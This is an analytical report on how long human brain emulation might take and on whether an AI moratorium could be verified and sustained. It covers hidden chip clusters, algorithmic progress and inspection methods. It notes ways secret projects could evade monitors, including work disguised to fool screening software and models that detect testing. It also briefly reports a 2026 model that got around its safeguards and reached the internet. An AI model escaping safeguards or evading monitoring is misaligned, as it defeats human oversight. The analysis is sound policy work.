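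Using more microscopes to finish the scan in one year instead of ten wouldn't reduce the proofreading, which would take at least 1.8 million person-years if the tracing software were no better than PATHFINDER is now. A government in a hurry might do better to spend first on tracing software and buy most of the microscopes later.

More microscopes would not show how a synapse changes over time, because each block of fixed tissue records only the moment when the brain died. The update rules that an emulation needs to learn would have to come from other experiments.

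## From a scan to a working mind, and the years it would take

Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only about 300 neurons, but nobody has yet built a computer model that does everything it does. No whole-worm model can learn to approach a smell it associates with food, for example, as a real worm can. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem, concludes that "a wiring diagram alone does not contain sufficient information to simulate a brain."

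The failure to model the worm may have more to do with missing data than with some deep obstacle, which would be less worrying. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the people who tried in the 2000s and early 2010s had the worm's wiring but almost no recordings of its neurons at work, partly because a crawling worm twists too much for software to track them. Even today the best recordings cover about half of the neurons for a few minutes, so modellers have had to guess many of the numbers in their equations.

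### Fast signals and slow changes

Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over the next few milliseconds. In one of the simplest models, the neuron's voltage V follows

τ dV/dt = −V + RI,

where I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the neuron's electrical resistance, and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back to zero. More detailed models track the ion channels in the cell membrane, and biologists have been testing equations of that kind on real neurons since the 1950s. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs, but researchers can find out on small animals whose wiring they already have.

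The equations are useless without the right parameter values. In his essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons estimates that even a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters. Modellers would like to set them by recording every neuron in a living brain, but nobody has recorded even 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. In mice, the best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times per second, or 20 million data points per second. Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion data points per second, 700 times as many, and a human brain 17.2 trillion.

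The update rules, by which synapses change with experience, are much less certain. One well-known rule depends on timing. If the sending neuron fires t milliseconds before the receiving one, the synapse between them gets stronger by

Δw = A e^(−t/s),

and if it fires just afterwards, the synapse gets weaker in a similar way. A scan can give a rough value for the strength w. But it can't directly show A or s, which vary between kinds of synapse and also depend on which chemicals, such as dopamine, are present at the time. An emulation would need these values for every kind of synapse. It would also need rules for changes that take hours, as cells make new proteins, and for changes that take days or weeks, as neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

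Rules like this one fit laboratory experiments in which researchers stimulate neurons in a regular pattern. Nobody knows whether they also describe the irregular activity of a brain in ordinary life. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual synapses in a living animal for days, in full molecular detail. No method can do this yet, because scans that detailed destroy the tissue.

Some signals also bypass the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated worm neurons with light and measured the response in other neurons, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram didn't predict, because neurons release chemicals that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 such signalling molecules of one type alone.

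Barry Bentley made a stronger claim at a meeting described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). He said that a synapse joins only about 1% of the pairs of worm neurons whose activity is correlated. Two neurons can be correlated because a third one drives both, so this figure is less bad for emulation than it sounds. The experiment with light is better evidence because it shows cause and effect.

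### What existing models leave out

The best-known worm model, OpenWorm, began in 2011 as a project open to volunteers. It combines a model of the nervous system with a detailed model of the body, and the virtual worm can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals go only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons get no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also connects the nervous system to a simulated environment and reproduces the worm's zigzag path, but its synapses never change strength.

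Another group trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict the activity of a worm's neurons for about 20 seconds. They learned the pattern of activity without copying the worm's wiring or the biology of its cells. However accurate they become, they are simulations rather than emulations by Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions.

Researchers at Berkeley published a model of the fruit fly brain in 2024 that used the real wiring of all 140,000 neurons. When they fed artificial sugar signals into its taste neurons, the same neurons became active as in recordings from real flies, and at roughly the same rates. The model also predicted parts of the circuit for grooming. This is probably the best evidence so far that a connectome with simple model neurons can predict something new. However, most of the virtual brain was silent during the test so that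 it wouldn't interfere, and the model can't fly, court a mate or learn.

Models of larger brains are much cruder. Zebrafish larva modellers have mostly worked on single circuits, such as the one that controls the eyes, while they wait for a complete connectome. For the mouse, the Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that models cover only certain regions, such as a column of the visual cortex with 230,000 neurons. That is about 0.3% of the neurons in a mouse's brain.

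At the other extreme, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human has, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real time, so the five minutes of brain activity it simulated took ten hours. The team had no human connectome, so they estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The model therefore fails the second condition for a minimal brain emulation, an accurate connectome. It shows that a supercomputer can run a network of this size, but it gives almost no evidence about whether such a network would think.

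### The fruit fly "upload" of 2026

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fly, and its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and it controlled a fly's body in a physics simulator.

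If the number is close to 125,000, the model covers about 89% of the fly's brain, just under the 90% minimum for a minimal brain emulation. The missing nerve cord is a more serious problem, because in a real fly it turns the brain's commands into movements of the legs and wings. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon had joined existing models of the brain and the body, apparently without modelling the cord. Other software must have turned the brain's commands into movements, and viewers of the video couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from the copied brain.

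Some neuroscientists accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises the company, wrote in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that he had told Eon not to announce an upload without very good evidence.

*The digital sphinx*, a paper that eLife published with its reviews, shows why a lifelike video is poor evidence. Its subtitle asks whether a worm brain can control a fly body. The researchers built this deliberately absurd combination and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for doing what its trainers want. One of the reviewers acknowledged that the result moved convincingly. Correct behaviour therefore can't show that a brain is correct, because training can produce it with the wrong brain.

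Carboncopies, a nonprofit that supports brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and success criteria, which the field lacks. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student quoted by the McGovern Institute, says there is no scientific consensus on what would be good enough. The lack of agreement weakens Soares's argument that emulation would give a moratorium a clear end. An inspector could easily reject the Fudan model or the Eon fly, but she would find it much harder to judge a human model that had a nearly complete connectome, behaved sensibly for an hour, and came from a laboratory whose funding depended on her approval. Researchers could settle the criteria using flies and fish, long before anyone had to apply them to a person.

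### What it would cost to find the update rules

The most direct way to find the update rules is to measure them in neurons grown from stem cells. Researchers would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a chosen way with certain chemicals present, wait for minutes or hours, then preserve it and examine its molecules. Preserving the neuron kills it, so they would need two neurons to learn what happens after ten minutes and after three hours.

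Robots and microscopes could do most of this. If each neuron takes half an hour to image, one microscope can image about 17,000 a year, so 60 microscopes could make a million measurements in that time. At $30–100 per measurement for materials and microscope time, plus tens of millions for equipment, the total would be about $100 million. A hundred million measurements would need about 6,000 microscopes and cost perhaps $5–10 billion, even with some savings from scale. That is comparable to the cost of the microscopes needed for the cheapest way to scan a human brain.

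Nobody knows which of these numbers is closer to what an emulation needs. Neuroscientists have catalogued roughly 3,000 types of cell in the human brain. Testing each type in ten chemical conditions, with ten patterns of stimulation and three waiting times, would take

3,000 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 900,000

measurements, or about a million. But a synapse has a cell on each side, and if the rule depends on both types, there are up to nine million pairs to test before anyone varies the conditions. Many of those pairs never connect, and many types probably share a rule, so the true number could be far lower. It could also be higher than a hundred million if the rules depend heavily on context.

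Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse. A simulation shows every moment of the process, so they might need ten to a hundred times fewer simulations than experiments. At present, this is far too expensive. Simulating ten seconds of one chemical pathway in one synapse takes about 2,400 hours on a single processor core. Simulating several pathways for a few hours would take roughly 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, as much as the AI training runs that the MIRI draft agreement monitors. Each of these simulations would cost $20,000 to $2 million, so a million would cost at least $20 billion. Better algorithms might reduce this enormously, but people would have to find them without advanced AI.

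Researchers would need to do most of this work only once, because individuals differ mainly in their wiring, while the machinery that changes it is largely the same in everyone. Genes do affect that machinery, so a personal emulation might require some extra experiments on the volunteer's own cells.

Neurons in a dish also live in artificial conditions, without a body, sleep or hormones, so researchers would have to test the rules in a whole emulation and compare it with a living animal over weeks or months. This is another reason to begin with flies and fish, in which they can measure wiring, chemistry and activity in the same individual. Zanichelli and colleagues hope to learn how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules in these animals, and then to apply the method to mammals, whose brains are too large to record completely.

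The method may not transfer well from worms to humans. Most worm neurons, for example, don't fire in the all-or-nothing way that human neurons do. A mouse would be a much better guide to a human, but researchers can check the predictions on only about 1% of a mouse's neurons at once.

### Forecasts of human emulation

Schons's forecast, on which djbinder relies, is the most specific. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a zebrafish larva in three to eight years if the field receives around $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic, and says the costs could easily be off by a factor of ten, the mouse date by ten years, and the human date by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation could therefore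 come anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

The mouse gives reason to doubt the early end of that range. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a complete wiring diagram of the mouse will take another 10 to 15 years, which means 2036 at the earliest. To emulate a mouse in the 2030s, researchers would then have at most three years to turn the diagram into a working emulation, a step they have spent forty years on for the worm.

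An Allen Institute article also gives three to eight years for flies and fish, and "a few decades" for humans. The article describes the 2025 report that Schons led, which one of the institute's researchers co-authored, so this isn't an independent forecast.

Schons says an emulation must include the way wiring changes with experience, so his forecast should cover an emulation that can learn. But he doesn't separately estimate the cost or time needed to find the rules for those changes in mammals. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals.

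The only formal model of the timing is Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). It treats the necessary computing power, funding, scanning technology and understanding of neuroscience as uncertain. A program picks a random value for each, calculates when emulation would arrive, and repeats this many times to produce a range of dates. According to the abstract, there is a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it is feasible at all.

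Sandberg's median may be 2059 rather than 2064, the year people sometimes cite. In *Computing cost floor soon*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes a passage from Sandberg's paper that gives a 10% chance of emulation before 2040, 25% before 2047, 50% before 2059 and 75% before 2074. The dates may differ because Sandberg revised the paper, at least one copy of which is labelled "version 1.2". The five-year difference hardly matters for a plan that might take half a century. It matters more that all these percentages are conditional on emulation being possible.

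Hanson objected that the model assumes the cost of computing will stop falling around 2040, which he thought too pessimistic. But the assumption is reasonable under a moratorium like the one in MIRI's draft agreement, which would stop research into better AI chips. The model might even be too optimistic in that case, since computing would stop getting cheaper sooner.

Estimates were further apart at the Foresight workshop, which brought together thirty researchers in 2023. Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome suggested that it might be possible to upload a human within five years, and to scan the brain in one year for less than $100 million. But even the cheapest set of microscopes for such a scan would cost about $4 billion. Less than two of the five years remain, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

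Another group at the workshop proposed a brain model that would include glia, the cells that support neurons and may take part in computation. They thought a complete version would take 50 years. The Foresight Institute asked participants when AGI would arrive but didn't publish a group forecast for emulation, so the workshop mainly shows how much people in the field disagree.

*Futures with Digital Minds* surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median 20% chance that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These figures are only a rough guide to when emulation might arrive, because the experts thought that machine learning would probably produce the first such computers. If an emulated human would be conscious, emulation by 2050 can't be more likely than a digital mind of any kind by then, so anyone who accepts the survey's median should give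 emulation less than a 50% chance, and perhaps much less. The experts also weren't forecasting for a world in which governments had halted AI and spent the money on brain emulation.

### What a crash programme could shorten

The field is tiny compared with the largest past government projects. The Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak and cost more than $250 billion in today's money. The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion and took thirteen years. Brain emulation has perhaps 5,000 people at most, counting everyone in overlapping fields, and those who work on it directly probably spend $20–100 million a year. If the whole path to a human emulation cost $30 billion, which is consistent with Schons's estimate, paying for it at that rate would take at least 300 years.

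Money would help a great deal at first. A government could pay several teams to try different labels, microscopes and models at once, and it could collect complete data from hundreds of flies and fish instead of a handful.

People would be harder to find than money. Schons points out that much of the laboratory work depends on skills that take years or decades to learn. If the field started with 500 people and grew by 25% a year, it would have about 4,700 after ten years and 43,000 after twenty. A moratorium would put thousands of AI researchers out of work, and some of them could use their skills to fit brain models, but they couldn't quickly learn to prepare brain tissue.

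Several steps have to happen in order, however much anyone spends:

- Neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before an experiment on them can begin.
- Researchers have to analyse one round of experiments before they can design the next.
- Someone has to show that an emulation of a small brain works before it makes sense to commit to the data for a mouse, and a mouse emulation has to work before anyone scans a human for the same purpose.
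- Testing whether an emulation learns and changes like a real animal over six months requires watching a real animal for six months.

If one round of experiments on the update rules took six months, from growing the neurons to planning the next round, a project could complete only twenty rounds in ten years. More money could add measurements to each round, which helps if researchers already know what to measure, but much less if they keep discovering that something important is missing. For instance, they might learn after several years that a hormone nobody had included affects how memories last.

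The comparison with Apollo makes brain emulation look easier than it is, because Apollo's engineers knew the physics of getting to the Moon when they began. The Human Genome Project is a better comparison for scanning, since it started with a method that worked and made it much faster and cheaper. But more than twenty years after biologists finished reading the genome, they still can't predict most of what a cell will do from its DNA sequence. Finding the brain's update rules may be more like trying to make those predictions.

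The billion-dollar Human Brain Project disappointed people and, according to the Foresight Institute, damaged the field's credibility. A government that paid for a human scan too early could damage it again, and might lose public support halfway through a moratorium.

Losing advanced AI would slow some of these steps more than others. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the whole process much, because chemistry and biology limit the speed of so many stages. If he is right, a moratorium would delay emulation relatively little, provided that the tools for tracing neurons stay legal. But his forecast assumes that software will soon do almost all the proofreading, and today's best tool is still far from doing that for a human brain. If the update rules turn out to need enormous simulations of molecules, losing AI would delay emulation much more.

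### Three durations without advanced AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, 2026) recommends using forecasts of AGI as scenarios to prepare for, because the methods behind them are too immature to support a single date. The same advice fits emulation, which has fewer forecasts and no record of past ones coming true. Three durations cover most of the range between Schons's optimistic date and his latest one. Each starts when governments halt AI and begin to fund emulation properly, and ends with a generic human emulation that can learn and has passed long tests.

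| Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulate a fly or fish that learns | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Emulate a mouse | 7 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| Scan, build and test a human emulation | 8 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| **Total** | **20 years** | **40 years** | **70 years** |

The short estimate of twenty years follows Schons's dates. It assumes that generous funding makes up for the loss of advanced AI, that a few million measurements are enough for the update rules, and that the mouse emulation works without many restarts. The human stage then includes a few years to build the microscopes and scan the brain, and a few more to trace the neurons and test the result, without emulating a monkey first. Since all of this has to go well, twenty years is close to a best case.

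The middle duration adds the first 20 years of Schons's margin for error. It leaves time for the field to train enough people and to recover from one or two serious surprises, such as a missing label that forces researchers to scan another set of mice. A programme that began now would finish around 2066, a few years after the dates from Sandberg's model. He didn't assume a crash programme, which should speed up emulation, or a halt to chip research, which should delay it. Forty years is therefore the most sensible single number for planning, though the evidence for it is thin.

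The long duration adds Schons's full 50 years. Emulation could take that long if each type of synapse needs its own rules, hundreds of molecules matter, and the model must also include glia and hormones. It could also take longer than 70 years, or never work, if there is no level of detail below which the brain's workings can be ignored. No forecaster has a good way to estimate the chance of that.

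The division into stages is a judgement, and the totals are more reliable than the individual rows. Some of the work can overlap. For example, factories could build microscopes for the human scan while researchers test the mouse, but a government would risk billions on equipment that might record the wrong things.

The emulations might also not be ready for work when they first run. Much of what people know probably depends on the exact pattern of their synapses, and a model that blends the wiring of many people could lose most of it. Such a model might learn as well as a normal human but have no language or mathematics, and then somebody would have to raise and educate it. At human speed, this would add about twenty years before it could do research. Builders could avoid the delay by taking all the wiring from one educated volunteer and only the update rules from other people and from cells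 in dishes. That emulation might keep the volunteer's skills even if nobody could show that it was the same person.

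## How illicit training gets cheaper during a moratorium

Emulating a human brain would probably take between twenty and seventy years without advanced AI, so a moratorium meant to allow time for it would have to last at least that long. The MIRI draft agreement limits the number of operations in a training run, but reaching any given level of capability takes fewer operations every year, so a limit that prevents dangerous systems in the first year may do little to prevent them by the twentieth.

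Better algorithms cause most of the fall in the cost of illicit training. Cheaper chips also make large hidden clusters easier to build, and anyone who breaks the rules can start from an existing model.

### How fast the cost of training falls

The draft agreement assumes that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, if a model took 9,000 chips to train, someone could match it two years later with 1,000.

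The number comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. They start from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error L from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

They then replace N and D with "effective" sizes that grow exponentially over time, and find the growth rates that best fit real models. If a new model makes fewer errors than an old one of the same size, the difference is counted as an improvement in algorithms. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and the estimate covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two similar figures. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4 a year, and a study based on prices found about 3.

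More recent estimates are higher. In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C. They related it to training computation F by

C = k log F + b,

where b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed C fell each year by a factor of

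exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Small errors in k matter a lot because it is inside an exponential. The factor is 4 for one generation of Llama models and 20 for another, and the full range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got about 9.

The highest estimate comes from the team that wrote the draft agreement. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly factor at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that needed the least training computation for their ability. Unlike the 2024 paper, it includes gains from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. "Catch-up" means reaching a level that someone else has already reached, which a hidden project would have to do first.

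One reader thought this was an overestimate. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on tests, and test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also get some of their ability from reasoning for longer when people use them, which doesn't count as training computation. The reply was that learning to reason is a real advance, as earlier design changes were. In the comments on the forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a defender of the estimate also pointed out that the factor was still 16 to 26 at capability levels that didn't depend on a few questionable models.

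All of these numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data. If so, a ban on algorithm research would leave much of the improvement unchecked unless it also covered data.

### Sixteen chips against a frontier run

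Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the 16 H100s that the draft lets people keep undeclared would do

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. Suppose that the largest training run before the halt used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 2,500 times as much. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after

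t = ln(2,500) / ln(g)

years. This gives about 7 years if g is 3, and 4.4 years if g is 6. With MIRI's estimates of 16 to 60, it takes only two or three years. To keep the gap open for 30 years, g would have to stay below 2,500^(1/30), or about 1.3. For the forty years that emulation might plausibly take, it would have to stay below 1.22.

The calculation assumes that progress is steady, that the owner of the chips knows about every improvement, that improvements help small runs as much as large ones, and that memory and data don't limit the run. The details of the hardware matter less. With a threefold improvement each year, a frontier run ten times larger would add only two years to the time needed to close the gap. The faster 8-bit arithmetic that Scher and colleagues assume would shorten it by about ten months.

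When the gap closes, the owner has only matched what AI could do when the halt began. The draft lets companies keep running models at that level, so this wouldn't be a disaster in itself, but the new model would be outside all monitoring. After another seven years of progress at the same rate, a year of training on those sixteen chips would be equivalent to a training run 2,500 times larger than any before the halt.

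The coalition could lower its limits as algorithms improved, but at a threefold improvement each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong to try. So a halt that lasts for decades can't rely on counting chips and has to slow algorithmic research.

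### Cheaper chips and existing models

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites estimates that computing capacity per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and capacity per watt by about 1.6. These gains would make it easier to exceed the draft's limit without being noticed, but they wouldn't raise the limit itself, which is on computing capacity. A cluster of 5,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. If capacity per watt kept growing by a factor of 1.6 a year for ten years, a cluster with the same capacity would use about as much as 50 homes.

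Besides restricting research into better chips, the coalition could limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Chips typically last only a few years in service, so a hidden cluster would need replacements over a long halt, and most of the factories that could make them would be under inspection.

Existing models are a more immediate problem. Companies have published the weights of many large models, the numbers produced by training, and nobody can take them back. Someone who starts from one of these models doesn't have to repeat the expensive part of the training. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using published models but want to prevent large changes to them, so they would limit further training to 10^23 FLOP. The sixteen chips in the example would reach that limit in six months, but would need five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit for new models.

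The danger then depends on how much further training can improve an existing model. Recent improvements have been large, and developers made reasoning models largely this way. Scher and colleagues worry that a new method might, with little warning, get much more out of a small amount of further training. The most capable models are usually not public, but a government might steal one. Scher and Thiergart note that protecting model weights against the most capable states could take many years.

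### Finding and watching the chips

Under the draft, countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and move it into a declared facility. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

New chips should be fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them, and two or three firms make most of the special memory the processors need.

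Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to locate. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table repeats the worked example for hidden clusters of different sizes.

| Hidden H100s | Difficulty of finding them | Years to match the frontier run at 3× a year | At 6× a year | Fastest yearly progress that keeps the gap open for 30 years |
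|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | quite difficult | 7.1 | 4.4 | 1.30× |
| 100 | becoming difficult | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.22× |
| 1,000 | unclear | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.13× |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.05× |

A government could probably hide more chips than a private group could. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could conceal clusters of 5,000 and use several of them for one training run. They suggest that a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford this, even if it cost 30% more than using a single site. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for suspicious buildings, most of which would turn out to be ordinary data centres.

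Tracking chips from the factory doesn't help find those that are already missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A project that gathered even 100,000 of them could repeat the frontier run in about five months without any algorithmic progress. If a search found 99% of those 100,000, 1,000 would still be missing.

Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Inspectors could therefore connect small groups of chips to one another with slow cables, which would make large training runs impractical but still let the chips run finished models. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the owner's declared work and compare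 the results.

Most of the more convenient tools, such as tamper-proof controls built into the chips, still need years of development. Until they are ready, inspectors would have to stay on site or keep the chips switched off. A moratorium of several decades would allow plenty of time to develop the tools, so these measures should become less necessary. Undeclared chips would remain a problem, because none of these methods work on a chip that nobody has found.

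If one country suspected another of hiding a site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one, so China or the United States could block an inspection of itself. Each would still have its own intelligence services watching the other.

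### Watching the researchers

The draft would divide restricted research into controlled research, which could continue under supervision, and prohibited research, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

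Checking compliance with these rules is harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) describes 28 ways to check compliance or support those checks. To find secret projects, it relies mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Software could screen their code for forbidden work, and auditors could work in their offices, as government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant.

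Scher thinks reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips would be especially valuable. If a secret laboratory discovered a much better training method, it would want to use it on a large cluster, but the inspectors there would notice a technique that wasn't on the list. The laboratory would be left with the chips it had hidden. If code review works, undetected research is much less dangerous as long as the hidden clusters are small.

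It can't work in a data centre that nobody knows about, and Scher calls secret data centres the hardest part of the problem. His other methods also have gaps:

- Users might disguise forbidden work so that the screening software classified it as permitted.
- Signed statements from employees wouldn't stop a competent adversary.
- Inspectors could test a model for unexplained improvements only if they had access to it, and some models can now tell when they are being tested.
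- Improvements in training data would be hard to define and hard to detect.

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but they are less confident that agencies would notice a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban on research. He also warns that governments could misuse the same monitoring tools for political repression, a risk that would last as long as the ban.

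### How much a ban would slow research

All estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which thousands of people worked on AI, published many of their results and ran very large experiments. Under a ban, most of them would leave the field, and those who continued illegally would find it hard to share their work or test it at scale. Supporters of a moratorium can reasonably expect much slower progress.

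Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a fall to 10% would cut the rate of progress from 3 times a year to 3^0.1, or about 1.12 times a year. Sixteen chips would then need 71 years to match the old frontier. Even if the original rate was 6 times a year, they would need 44 years.

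Progress may not fall in proportion to effort, however. A small group would presumably try the most promising ideas first, so a tenth of the effort might produce more than a tenth of the progress. If progress scaled with the square root of effort, for example, the rate would be 1.41 times a year, and the gap would close in 22 years. An emulation programme on the most optimistic schedule would just finish in that time, but one that took forty years would not.

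There is good evidence that large experiments matter. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern methods with LSTMs, a type of neural network that was common a decade ago. For models about as capable as a transformer trained with only 10^15 FLOP, the combined improvements it tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. At the scale of the largest models of 2023, it estimates a gain of about 3,360 times. Over ten years, these gains average 1.2 times a year for the tiny models and 2.3 times a year for the large ones. Training on the sixteen chips falls between these scales, so its efficiency may improve more slowly than the usual estimates.

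At the larger scale, nearly all of the gain came from switching from LSTMs to transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Progress under a ban might therefore be slow for long periods, with occasional large jumps, which would be harder for inspectors to prepare for than a steady trend.

A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most clever ideas in AI would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers find them by trial and error. But the thread includes the concession that hardware limits will not be enough "if we wait long enough".

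The best evidence on the other side concerns small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. The draft lets anyone own 16 H100s without declaring them, enough to run about 200 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each in a year. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

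These findings are compatible. Researchers can discover many ideas with little compute, but AI developers report that ideas which work in small tests often fail in large ones, so someone has to run large tests to find out which to keep. A secret group with a small cluster needs those tests less, because it only has to know what works on its own machines, but the gains available to it are probably also smaller.

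All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects that AI systems will probably be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project could then run copies of an AI researcher instead of recruiting experts, which would make interviews and whistleblowing less effective, as would copies of an emulated researcher. The estimate that effort would fall to 1–10% would then be of little use, because hidden chips could run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. Governments that began a halt this late would have to find the chips that could run these systems and also stop the systems from spreading.

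## Whether governments would keep a moratorium for decades

Even a ban that inspectors could enforce would last only as long as governments wanted it to. Nobody has yet stopped frontier AI development for even one year, and if emulation took forty years, the ban would have to last through ten American presidential elections.

### The pauses of 2026

So far, only companies have paused, and only for weeks at a time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models in September 2026, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects are continuing in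 the meantime, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right, but forty years is about 350 times as long. The laws he wants are also modest compared with a forty-year moratorium. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he asked Congress to let the government halt development temporarily, and to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These could last much longer than a pause, but would allow AI to keep improving up to the limit. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, and covers internal controls and outside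 auditors but doesn't require a halt in development.

A working paper that more than two dozen researchers published in October proposes the longest pause with a worked-out mechanism. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two of the researchers describe a halt of perhaps ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Ten years is half the most optimistic estimate of how long emulation would take.

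The United States and China, which would have to lead any coalition, are talking about AI but not about stopping it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would hold talks by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but Trump said that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation of superintelligence, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

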